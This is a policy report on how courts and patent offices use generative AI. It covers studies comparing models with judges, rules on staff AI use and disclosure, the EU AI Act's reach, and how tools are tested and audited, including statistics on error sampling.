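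The best evidence on time pressure in patent examination predates generative AI. In a study cited by Jang and colleagues, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found that American examiners grant more patents after promotions that cut their time per application, and that the additional patents are worse than average. The study followed the same examiners through several promotions, so differences in ability between examiners could not explain the results.

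Promotion also brings experience, which could make an examiner faster or more willing to grant. But experience alone does not easily explain why the additional patents were worse. If AI search saves an examiner an hour, the effect on quality depends on whether the examiner can spend it on the same application. The office has paired its expanded AI search with heavier workloads, so at least some of the time saved will go to other applications.

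Managers can create over-reliance even when nobody trusts the model, by leaving staff too little time to check its output. An examiner who suspects that a search missed something, or a research attorney who wants to open one more page, may not have time to look. Training them about automation bias would not help much.

### What would judges import by deferring to a model?

If judges defer to a model, its tendencies will influence their decisions. Posner and Saran studied these tendencies by giving language models cases that other researchers had given to American federal judges.

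The first case was an appeal by a general convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. The original experimenters gave some of the 31 judges a precedent that supported the conviction and others one that supported overturning it. They also told some judges that the general had expressed regret and worked for reconciliation, and others that he had mocked the court. This difference was legally irrelevant, but the judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic general, and they gave the precedent little weight. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same case, and the model followed the precedent and ignored the general's character. Law students had done much the same in an earlier experiment.

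In the second, more ordinary case, a woman was seriously injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. The judge had to choose between Nebraska law, which would allow the full amount, and Kansas law, which at the time would limit it to $250,000.

Which state's law was the right choice depended on where the judge sat. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a flexible standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which person was more sympathetic, which made eight versions in total.

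In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), 61 federal judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. Neither the judges nor the model favoured the more sympathetic person.

The judges seem to have disliked the limit on damages, so their choices were not entirely random. The law required the limit in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%. The gap was eight percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard, which gave judges more freedom. A judge who wanted to compensate the injured woman fully could therefore award her $500,000 less by deferring to GPT-5.

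Whether that would be an improvement depends on what judges should do. People who want courts to treat like cases alike will prefer the model. Posner and Saran take seriously the opposite view, that judges who bend a rule to avoid an unjust result help the law develop and keep public support. They also doubt that all the judges' departures were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, and a judge could reasonably decide that the place of the accident mattered more than the couple's home state. If so, GPT-5 consistently gave one acceptable answer rather than the only correct one.

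As Posner and Saran acknowledge, the 200 runs also show only how one model responds to eight versions of one case, so they are not comparable to 200 judges. This makes deference risky too, because if every judge in a state used the same model, its mistakes would affect all of them. GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 50%, almost the same as the judges, but for a different reason. It applied South Dakota's standard correctly every time and Wyoming's rule incorrectly every time. A Wyoming court that deferred to it would have decided all of these cases wrongly.

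Newer models generally did better. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while two other reasoning models, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, scored 79% and 75%. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, scored 90%. Models released since are stronger, so they would probably follow such rules at least as strictly.

Sentencing shows the same mixture of benefit and risk. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Greater consistency is fairer to defendants if the typical sentence is about right, but if it is too harsh, more defendants will be punished too harshly.

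Models are sometimes inconsistent or swayed by irrelevant facts. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for two human biases. One is the halo effect, in which prestige influences unrelated judgments. When employees sued for discrimination, the models awarded them 1.6 to 3 times as much if the employer was prestigious, compared with three times for people. The other is a tendency to see victims as more moral. The models rated a student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points for people.

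Liu averaged only about ten answers for each version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The variation between answers is also a concern. In the discrimination case, awards from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and a judge who asks only once may take whichever number the model gives as a reasonable starting point.

The wording of the question matters too. Posner and Saran gave their models both sides' arguments and a neutral question, so their results may not hold for a judge who asks only why a motion should fail. Schlegel warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that a prompt hinting at a conclusion can magnify the judge's confirmation bias.

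## What rules govern staff use of generative AI?

Most courts that have rules on generative AI let judges and staff use it for preparatory work, forbid them to let it decide cases, and require a person to check its output. Many of these rules are non-binding guidance, and they differ on whether the parties should be told that AI was used. The European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on some judicial tools, but only from December 2027. Patent examiners work under their offices' internal policies and under secrecy laws that long predate generative AI.

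### Guidance and binding rules

CEPEJ adopted its guidelines in December 2025 and describes them as "practical advice". They create no new legal duties, but they draw on treaties that bind governments, such as the European Convention on Human Rights.

The main English text is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers judges, their clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. This guidance uses "must" in places but sets no penalties. In October 2026 the judiciary added its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which mainly guides senior judges and officials in adopting and overseeing AI tools.

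The US federal courts sent interim guidance to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts calls its contents "suggestions" and "temporary guideposts". The courts never published it, so the public knows it only through a summary in the office's letter to Senator Grassley.

No permanent policy had replaced it by September 2026. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Reuters story, says the judges' task force had identified more than 60 issues, drafted 30 recommendations and expected to present more within a year. For now, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, as Judge Xavier Rodriguez told Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Australia is similar, with no governing body above the individual courts and tribunals, according to a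 speech by the president of its Administrative Review Tribunal.

Some judiciaries have issued binding rules on AI use. Brazil's National Council of Justice, whose resolutions bind every court it oversees, adopted Resolution 615 in 2025. The same year, the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy for the state's lower courts, and breaching it can lead to disciplinary action.

California's rule 10.430, which Hill (2025) presented in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*, required any court that did not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025. The policy must cover staff use for any purpose, but judges' use only for work other than deciding cases. A separate "standard", which in California is a recommendation, covers judges' use in deciding cases. The rules are therefore stricter for a clerk who drafts an email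 with a chatbot than for a judge who drafts an opinion with one. The likely reason is judicial independence, since administrators should not tell judges how to reach a decision, but an error in an opinion does more harm than one in an email.

Pakistan's Supreme Court addressed the use of generative AI in a judgment of April 2025. Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency* (2025) quotes Justice Mansoor Ali Shah's view that AI must never substitute for judicial decision-making. The court left the details to others and "strongly recommended" that two national bodies consider writing guidelines on permissible uses.

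### Permitted and forbidden tasks

All these texts forbid or warn against letting a model decide a case. The English position statement also bars AI from replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, an Australian comparison of international guidelines, reports that Kerala prohibits using AI for legal reasoning as well as for decisions. The Philippine Supreme Court adopted a framework with the same basic limit in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026).

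The rules differ much more on legal research. The English guidance lists it and legal analysis among the "tasks not recommended" for AI, but accepts summaries, emails and meeting notes. American federal judges, however, use AI most often for legal research. This is partly because the English warning is mainly about public chatbots, which don't answer from authoritative databases, whereas many American judges use AI features inside Westlaw.

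Justice Shah accepted the use of AI for research, drafting and "decision making support". The last term is hard to apply when judges ask a chatbot how to rule in a particular case, as some did in the JudgeGPT trial. The prompt may be the same whether a judge compares the answer with her own conclusion, which is support, or copies it, which delegates the decision.

CEPEJ gives the most detailed plan, which introduces tasks in order of risk:

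1. **Preparation.** The court trains staff, sets safety protocols and creates an oversight committee.
2. **Administration.** Staff use the tools to extract names and dates, answer simple procedural questions and transcribe recorded hearings.
3. **Routine drafting.** The tools draft standard documents and routine orders, index long files and compare the claim with the defence.
4. **Research and advice.** The tools suggest case law, summarise appeals and, in highly standardised cases, propose draft decisions. A court should start this stage only if the earlier ones went well and it has a plan for going back.

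CEPEJ wants courts to pilot generative AI in cases such as small claims and payment orders, where the amounts are fixed and all the evidence is in documents. Los Angeles debt cases fit that description well, but they also show a weakness in the criterion. Defendants in these cases rarely respond, so there is usually nobody on the other side to point out an error.

Cases about fundamental rights, children or detention require "full human judicial intervention", with AI limited to technical support. Wingate's restraining order, which dealt with free speech, would have been in this group.

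CEPEJ also wants to exclude models from work on new legal questions and recent legislation, where the American guidance recommends "extreme caution". One of CEPEJ's reasons is that a model's training data may not include a new law. This objection is weaker when software can retrieve the law and add it to the prompt. CEPEJ excludes constitutional questions because, it argues, rulings on them affect how citizens have chosen to govern themselves, so people should make them even if a model could do it well.

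### Approved tools and confidential files

English judges may use only approved tools for judicial work. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists the requirements: the data must stay in the UK, the contract must include business-grade data protection, and web access must be off. Turning off web access prevents the chatbot from sending case details to search engines or using unreliable web pages in its answers. It also prevents the chatbot from looking up judgments online, which is another reason not to use it for research.

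New York's court system likewise restricts judges and staff to approved products, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025) reports that the policy also covers court work on private devices. Arizona's list of approved tools also states what staff may use each one for, which is sensible because a chatbot that writes decent minutes may still cite cases that don't exist.

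CEPEJ prefers tools built for courts over general products, but general products were mentioned more often in its October 2025 survey. Of the 33 respondents, 46% said their courts used generative AI. Of those, 74% mentioned standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and 52% customised ones.

For commercial tools, CEPEJ wants a formal contract between the supplier and a public authority. The contract should bar the supplier from training models on court data without permission, set dates for destroying the data, and specify who is liable for a breach. The court should also be able to change suppliers without losing functions.

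CEPEJ unrealistically demands that courts use only interpretable models that show how they reach a result. Taken literally, this would exclude every leading language model, including the ones CEPEJ recommends customising, because researchers cannot yet fully explain how any of them produces its answers. A court could more easily meet the related demand that a tool show the source of each statement.

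Under the English guidance, judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world", even if they have turned off the chat history. A judge who enters private information by mistake should tell the leadership judge and the Judicial Office, and report any disclosure of personal data as a data incident.

CEPEJ recommends replacing names with codes on the court's own computers before entering the text into a model, but the remaining details can still identify people.

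Secrecy rules do nothing for accuracy. The errors in Wingate's order arose even though his law clerk had entered nothing confidential.

### Checking the output

All the main documents on staff use of generative AI require or recommend checking its output. The English position statement, for example, requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The American guidance recommends that users "independently verify" all AI output. South Carolina's policy forbids staff to use generative AI to draft memoranda, orders or opinions without direct human oversight and approval.

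The English guidance has a stricter rule that judges "must always read the underlying documents". Judges who follow it can use a summary to find their way around a file, but not as a substitute for reading the documents. Much of the time saving expected from summaries would then disappear.

None of these rules sets a minimum time for checking or defines what counts as a check. A law clerk could say they had verified a cited case whether they read all of it or only confirmed that it exists. Kerala comes closest to dealing with this, because its courts must record each use of AI and how a person verified the result.

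### Training

New York's policy requires AI training. Yet in June 2026 a consultant at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that the centre knew of no state court system that specifically required it for judicial officers. The centre may have overlooked New York, or may have meant training designed only for judges. Either way, required training is rare in American courts.

Judges seem to want AI training. In a survey of federal judges by Jaitley and colleagues, 73.8% of those who had been offered training attended, according to Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. England's Judicial College offers online and in-person sessions, guidance and recordings.

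CEPEJ says more than the others about what to teach. It recommends that judges learn where models tend to fail, which questions models cannot answer well, and how to resist what it calls the "bubble effect", in which judges are so impressed by the tool that they stop opening the original sources. The JudgeGPT trial suggests that training can change such habits.

### Who is responsible

The judge is responsible in every country discussed here. In England, judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and should talk to their clerks and assistants about how those staff use AI. Under the American guidance, the people who use AI and those who approve its use are also accountable, which could include a court manager who bought an unsuitable tool.

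Many countries protect judges from lawsuits over their decisions, so a person who lost money because of a fabricated fact may have no claim against the judge. CEPEJ says the state should pay for harm from judicial errors or failures of generative AI, and should not be able to use the technology's complexity as an excuse.

It also says that no one should require judges to use AI or to justify departing from its suggestions. China's FaXin reportedly does the opposite by alerting supervisors when a judge departs from its recommendation. Judges can hardly take full responsibility for their decisions if disagreeing with the software counts against them.

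### Should the parties know?

The sharpest disagreement is about disclosure. The table compares six sets of guidelines.

| Guidelines | Should judges disclose AI use? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | Yes; parties have a right to know which parts of a decision AI assisted | CEPEJ |
| Colombia | Yes; they must say whether, how and which tools they used in a decision | Victorian Law Reform Commission |
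| South Korea | Yes, where AI use significantly affects a criminal defendant's right to a defence | Victorian Law Reform Commission |
| US federal courts | They should consider whether to, and to whom | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
| England and Wales | Not generally | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary |
| New Zealand | No | Victorian Law Reform Commission |

The case for disclosure is that a losing party cannot tell from the judgment whether a summary left out a witness. A party who knew that a model had summarised the witness statements would have a reason to compare them with the judgment. Supporters can also argue that the parties need some new assurance that somebody has read the file, now that well-written reasons no longer provide it.

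Opponents of disclosure reply that a judge's preparation has always been private. Judges don't announce that a law clerk wrote the first draft or that they looked something up in a textbook. Opponents argue that the parties are entitled to sound reasons, and that they can check the written reasons no matter who drafted them. The two withdrawn American orders support this argument, because the lawyers found the errors without being told that AI was involved.

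A general duty to disclose AI use would also be hard to define. Some federal judges who had used Westlaw's AI research or similar tools said they did not use AI in their work. If every search with an AI feature counted as AI use, nearly every judgment might carry the same standard sentence, and the parties would learn nothing from it. Losing parties could also start arguing about the judge's prompts instead of the decision.

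The comparison with law clerks has limits, because a clerk works on one judge's cases and can explain what he or she did, while one faulty model can make the same mistake in hundreds of cases before many judges. No single party would notice the pattern. When someone discovers the fault, the court needs to know which decisions it may have affected.

A log can document AI use without a public statement in each judgment. Kerala requires courts to keep such a log. Brazil's Resolution 615 lets judges choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped to draft it, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically. An internal record would help an auditor more than a litigant, who may never learn that it exists.

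In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). If this is adopted, an expert could have to disclose using AI to prepare a report, while the judge could use AI to summarise the same report without disclosing it. English judges may soon have to defend that difference. They could reasonably answer that a witness statement is evidence, and its value depends on being the witness's own account, whereas a judgment is judged on its reasons.

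That answer is strongest when AI only polished wording or tidied a transcript, and weakest when a model selected the evidence the judge saw, because readers cannot tell from the published reasons what the model left out. A duty to disclose AI use only in summarizing evidence and drafting reasoning would give the parties the information they could use, without requiring a notice on every judgment. South Korea's guidelines take a similar approach by tying disclosure to the defendant's rights.

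### Which judicial uses the EU AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act places the heaviest duties short of a ban on systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. CEPEJ stresses that courts may still use such systems that meet the Act's requirements.

The Act's preamble excludes purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect how a court decides individual cases. Its examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff. Article 6(3) adds a wider exemption for systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished or only prepare for an assessment. The supplier itself judges whether a system qualifies and must document that judgment.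 The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

The table applies these rules to tasks that courts already give to AI. The entries marked "probably" and "unclear" are interpretations of the text.

| Task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and interpreting case law for a judge | Yes | Annex III names legal research |
| Drafting the reasons for a decision | Probably | This usually means applying law to facts |
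| Summarising witness evidence | Unclear | It is preparatory, but can shape the judge's view of the facts |
| Checking a finished judgment for inconsistencies | Probably not | A person has already done the work |
| Anonymising a judgment | No | The preamble names it as ancillary |

Classification depends on what the supplier intends the system for, so a general chatbot sold for office work does not count as a judicial tool. But under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the supplier's duties. A court that officially adopted an office chatbot for legal research might therefore have to produce the technical documentation and carry out the risk management that the Act requires of suppliers.

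Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires a court using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum review time per case, so a court could appoint a well-trained reviewer and still give them too little time.

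These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. For systems listed in Annex III, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write the technical standards that suppliers will use to show compliance.

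Courts may have even longer to comply for tools they already use. The original Act gave high-risk systems already on the market a grace period, which ran until August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The amendment keeps a grace period and clarifies which systems qualify.

The Act already requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly, as the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes. This duty applies to courts and patent offices that fall under the Act.

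### Patent offices

The USPTO's limits on generative AI are mostly internal policy, which the office can change without new legislation. They include the spring 2026 bar on using generative AI for official examination and the four conditions for future drafting aids, such as keeping the examiner as author. Examiners now appear to receive AI summaries of applications, so the office may already have loosened the bar, or it may not count reading a summary as part of official examination.

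US law requires the patent office to keep an application confidential until it is published, normally 18 months after the earliest filing date. The European Patent Convention, the treaty that established the European Patent Office, has a similar rule. An examiner who pasted an unpublished claim into a public chatbot would risk breaking these rules.

The USPTO's examining manual addressed the same problem for internet searches long before ChatGPT. Examiners must limit queries for an unpublished application to the general state of the art unless the office has a secure connection to the search provider. For example, an examiner could search for "heated steering wheel" but should not type in the whole claim. The rule is easy to extend to chatbots, and it explains why the office built Scout inside its own secure system.

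A leak after filing would not normally count as prior art against that application, because prior art has to come before the effective filing date. But a leak would stop an applicant who withdraws before publication from keeping the invention as a trade secret. It could also count as prior art against improvements that the applicant files later.

The European Patent Convention also limits what examiners could delegate to a model. A division, normally of three examiners, decides whether to grant the patent. It must give written reasons for a refusal and may rely only on grounds and evidence that the applicant has had a chance to answer. If a model found a new document on the day of the decision, the examiners would have to let the applicant respond before using it to refuse the application.

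The AI Act adds little to this, because Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, does not mention patent examination. A patent office is an administrative body, so the entry on judicial authorities does not obviously apply to its examiners. That entry would cover a tool used by a national court ruling on a patent's validity. The European Patent Office's boards of appeal are a harder case because they work much like courts. A system that evaluated examiners' performance could count as high-risk under the Act's rules on employment.

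It is uncertain whether the Act applies to the European Patent Office. The office has its headquarters in Munich, and the Act applies to organisations that use AI within the EU. But the office is an international organisation, not an EU body, and its members include Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The Act exempts international organisations only when they use AI in certain kinds of law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU, which suggests its drafters thought it could otherwise apply to them. Even if the Act does apply, enforcing it could be difficult, because a protocol to the European Patent Convention gives the office immunity from national courts for its official activities. A German regulator that wanted to inspect an examiner's AI tool would probably need the office's consent.

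## How are the tools tested and audited?

Courts and patent offices can check an AI tool before they adopt it, during a pilot and throughout its use, but they rarely do all three. In the UK, only seven of 45 AI tools in and around the justice system have a published evaluation. The US Patent and Trademark Office has faced closer official scrutiny, which showed that by July 2024 it had spent about $71.5 million on AI search without measuring whether examiners' searches had improved.

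### The Nuffield review of 45 British tools

The UK figures come from Sargeant's review for the Nuffield Foundation, published in July 2026. Sargeant searched government publications, academic work and suppliers' documents for AI tools in administrative, civil and family justice, and asked contacts in the field for more. For each tool, the review records who developed it, what it does and whether anyone has published an evaluation. Sargeant also collected 48 British studies with evidence on such tools, and 109 foreign ones to fill gaps.

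Of the 45 tools, 27 were live, 12 were pilots and six were still exploratory. Twenty-two of the live tools had no evaluation, so the newness of some tools doesn't fully explain the lack of evaluations. Courts and tribunals had 12 tools, more than any other area, but only one had a published evaluation, the 2020 survey of lawyers about disclosure software.

Existing evaluations mostly rely on staff reports of how much time they saved and whether they liked the output. Sargeant found no UK study of how people were affected when AI helped to sort, advise on or decide their cases. An evaluation could therefore show that officials were satisfied and worked faster even if some claimants lost because a summary left out part of their evidence.

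No evaluation of a deployed tool tested whether human review works. The Home Office came closest when it interviewed asylum officials about over-reliance. None of those who had used the AI summaries thought that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because an official who had relied on a misleading summary might not know it. Developers said that people review the output of 17 of the 45 tools and that nobody reviews the output of ten. It was unclear whether anyone reviews the output of the other 18. The developers were describing how the tools should work rather than what staff had been observed to do.

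Sargeant's review could count only published evaluations, so it may have missed tests that organisations ran privately. The 45 tools include chatbots for the public and software for social workers, so seven in 45 is not a rate for courts alone. The review mostly excluded criminal justice, and it did not count judges and lawyers who use ChatGPT on their own. Sargeant rated only nine of the 48 studies as strong evidence.

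Public inventories of tools have similar gaps. British government bodies publish Algorithmic Transparency Records, which describe the algorithms they use, but the Public Law Project, a legal charity, has identified far more public-sector algorithms than appear in the records. Inventories also go out of date. Sargeant lists the courts service's anonymisation tool as exploratory, although judges were already anonymising judgments in April 2026 with a language model, which may be a different tool.

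Brazil has a stronger system on paper, since its courts must register their AI tools on the national Sinapses platform. An inventory is most useful if it names the model each tool uses. Developers had not disclosed the model used in 26 of the British tools, so if researchers found a fault in one version of GPT, outsiders could not tell which of these tools it affected.

### Tests before adoption

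Before buying a tool, a court can run it on old cases with known answers and compare its errors with those of its own staff. It should set the pass mark first, because otherwise any result can look good enough. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) advises American courts to make these checks more rigorous for riskier uses. Researchers measured the accuracy of the Los Angeles default judgment tool and tried it out on law students before their planned study at the court.

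The USPTO had no pass mark for its patent classifier. The office built the first version itself, to assign classification codes to applications and mark the codes that match what the applicant claims. The marked codes determine which examiner receives an application and how much time the examiner gets for it. An early business case said the tool would succeed if examiners challenged "less than X%" of its markings, but nobody replaced the X with a number.

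The office later stopped rolling out the part that assigned codes because of performance and maintenance problems, and kept only the marking. In October 2022 it hired a contractor to build a better version. Its new measures of success included "an overall efficient and cost-effective system", which, like the missing percentage, is hard to test.

### Pilots with a comparison group

A pilot can show what a tool changes only if someone does the same work without it. The fairest way to choose who gets the tool is at random. Citizens Advice, a British charity, did this when it tested Caddy, an assistant that drafts answers for its advisers. For each question, the adviser was randomly assigned help from either Caddy or, as before, a supervisor. This design suits courts well because the same staff work with and without the tool, so differences in ability largely cancel out.

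Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice. But the government team that helped develop the tool published only selected results in a blog post, without the sample size or the method. The team wrote that the trial "wasn't without issues" and promised a further post, which had not appeared when Sargeant finished the review. Meanwhile, Caddy had spread to six local offices, and a national expansion was planned.

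In April 2026 HMCTS promised to "test, learn, then grow" when adopting AI in the English courts, but it gave no test results.

GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), a review of patent quality, found that the USPTO had not evaluated the outcomes of seven of 14 pilot programmes to help decide whether to expand them. The pilots tested changes to examination in general, not only AI.

Another problem with the ASAP! search pilot was that applicants volunteered for it. If their applications had gone through faster, that might have been because they were better prepared. The office could have accepted every suitable applicant and sent the AI list to a random half, but with only 76 petitions granted, even a large effect would have been hard to detect.

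### Logs and incident reports

A log lets an auditor reconstruct what happened in a case. It should contain the prompt, the output, the model version, any documents the software retrieved and any changes the user made. Courts in Kerala and Brazil already have to keep records of AI use.

With those records, Brazil's National Council of Justice could check a random sample of AI-assisted decisions from many courts. The council investigated the judge in Acre who cited false precedents from ChatGPT, but investigating a single ruling, while useful for discipline, does not show how common such errors are.

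Usage logs are easy to misuse as a measure of success. The USPTO tracks how many examiners use its AI search tools, but it had not set targets for usage or tracked whether the examiners' searches improved.

An incident report should lead to a correction and help the institution identify errors that might recur. The USPTO has an internal system for this, though it isn't specific to AI. When the agency's quality reviewers find a mistake in an examiner's work, the system notifies the examiner's department. If the examiner was about to allow a patent that breaks one of the main legal requirements, the system also puts the application on hold. But any manager in the department can lift the hold without correcting the mistake.

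American federal courts have no national count of AI errors in their orders. When a court removes a faulty order, as happened in Mississippi, it makes the error harder for others to study.

### What a clean sample can prove

An institution can also check a random sample of finished work. Suppose a court handles 30,000 debt cases a year with an AI tool, and reviewers check 300 of them and find no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If p is the true error rate and n is the number of cases checked, then

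chance of finding no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tool that gets one case in 100 wrong would therefore pass this check about one time in 20. Statisticians commonly use 5% as the cut-off, which gives a shortcut called the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of cases checked

If the court checks 300 cases, the ceiling on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%, which means up to 300 errors a year in 30,000 cases. The table shows how the ceiling falls as the court checks more cases. The last column assumes 14.1 minutes per case, the reviewers' average in the Los Angeles audit.

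| Cases checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 30,000 cases | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 900 | 24 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 300 | 71 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90 | 235 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 705 hours |

If the reviewers find even one error in 300 cases, the ceiling rises to about 1.6%, or more than 470 cases a year.

The rule holds only if the reviewers notice every error, the sample is random, and the tool does not change. If reviewers miss 40% of errors, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with a true rate of about 1.7%, or 500 cases a year. A court that checks only the cases staff find suspicious will probably find more errors per hour, but it cannot estimate the overall rate from those cases.

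A low average can also hide a high error rate for some people. If only 30 of the 300 cases involve defendants over 65, finding no errors in those 30 rules out only error rates above about 10%. Sargeant describes an Australian tool that sends requests for free legal help to the right team of lawyers. Its score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 overall but 0.54 for older people. The gap remained even in the areas of law where the tool did best. The researchers found the gap only because they calculated a separate score for each group, which no UK study in the review had done.

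### The patent office's own quality reviews

The USPTO's quality assurance office already reviews a random sample of office actions to check whether examiners applied the law correctly. These reviews cover all examination, not just the use of AI, but a missed document is an error whether the examiner or the search tool missed it. If reviewers also recorded which AI results the examiner had seen, the USPTO could use the same sample to study its tools.

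Two official auditors have found weaknesses in the reviews. GAO found that in 2023, between 92% and 98% of patents met each of the four main legal requirements, but only 84% met all four. The separate figures make the lower combined rate easy to overlook, and the office had no target for it.

Supervisors also review their own examiners' work, and GAO concluded that these reviews probably overstate the quality of that work. Supervisors do not have to choose the work at random and can leave some errors out of an examiner's evaluation. An examiner can get a passing quality score even if every piece of reviewed work contains an error.

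The other auditor is the U.S. Department of Commerce's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog. Its 2025 report, *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent*, examined what happened after quality reviewers found errors in the examination of continuing applications, which build on an applicant's earlier ones. In a sample of 65 office actions with known errors, supervisors had failed to correct 23. In ten of those cases, the office issued a patent even though its reviewers had found that the examiner should have rejected a claim.

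The inspector general projected from this sample that supervisors had left 1,040 of 2,938 errors uncorrected over three years (23/65 × 2,938). A sample of 65 is small, so if it was a simple random sample, the true number could plausibly be between about 700 and 1,400. Even 700 would mean that about a quarter of the errors found by the office's checks went uncorrected.

Both auditors also found that the office rechecked too few of the reviews that found no error. If a reviewer overlooks a mistake, it is not counted in the statistics. A court that samples AI-assisted orders would have the same problem, and could reduce it by giving some of the orders in which the first reviewer found no error to a second reviewer who does not know the first one's verdict.

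The USPTO agreed with all six of the inspector general's recommendations on quality reviews but had not fully implemented any of them by 31 March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). In late 2025, GAO still listed its eight recommendations as open.

In fiscal year 2026, the USPTO added reviews of areas where examiners' statistics differ most from the norm. These reviews are a sensible way to find inconsistent examiners, but they may miss errors from a shared AI tool. If the tool overlooks the same kind of document for everyone, no examiner will stand out, so the office would still need its random reviews to notice the problem.

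### The audit of AI search

The most detailed official audit of patent examination tools is the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The auditors studied two of the six AI tools the USPTO was using in March 2024: the classifier and the examiners' search features (More Like This Document and Similarity Search).

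The search features were supposed to suggest additional prior art. A USPTO official told the auditors that the office had broadly defined success as releasing the tool. The office had begun to collect data on whether searches had become more thorough, but had not finished. The auditors did not test the searches, so they established only that the office could not tell whether the tool works well.

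Early planning was part of the problem. The director at the time had ordered the search tool on a short schedule, and the business case contained no risk assessment or measures of success. The developers consulted examiners only after they had started work. The office also had no plan for risks specific to AI. It relied on its ordinary approval process for computer systems, which covers cybersecurity and privacy but not whether a search tool finds the most important document.

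The auditors also surveyed examiners. Of the respondents who had used the features, 40% were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36% with Similarity Search. The auditors warned against applying these results to all examiners because only 1,822 of 8,805 completed the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

The office accepted all five recommendations and had implemented three by the end of March 2026, including a plan for managing AI risks. The two outstanding recommendations were to involve users earlier in projects and to set measurable objectives for the two tools. The office had required examiners to use one of these tools, AI search, on every application since July 2025, three months after the audit.

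### Why audits are difficult

Many legal questions have no agreed correct answer. Even with written guidelines, the reviewers in the Los Angeles audit disagreed on some fairly factual points. A court's past judgments are also a poor guide to the correct answer, because they record what judges decided rather than whether they were right. Auditors can start with questions that have clear answers, such as whether a quotation appears in the source, and use several independent reviewers for the rest. They should also publish how often the reviewers disagreed, since a tool cannot reasonably score higher than the people who set the standard.

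The supplier of a commercial model can update it with little notice and withdraw the old version, and the new one may do better on some tasks and worse on others. The documents the tool searches and its built-in instructions can also change, and so can users' behaviour, for example if they check less as they come to trust the tool. Sargeant therefore recommends quick, repeated tests alongside slower independent studies. A court could keep a private set of old cases with agreed answers and run them again after every update. It could also use a downloadable model and keep it unchanged, but it would then miss later improvements. Of the 13 British tools whose developers disclosed the type of model, 11 used proprietary ones, which outsiders can test but not inspect.

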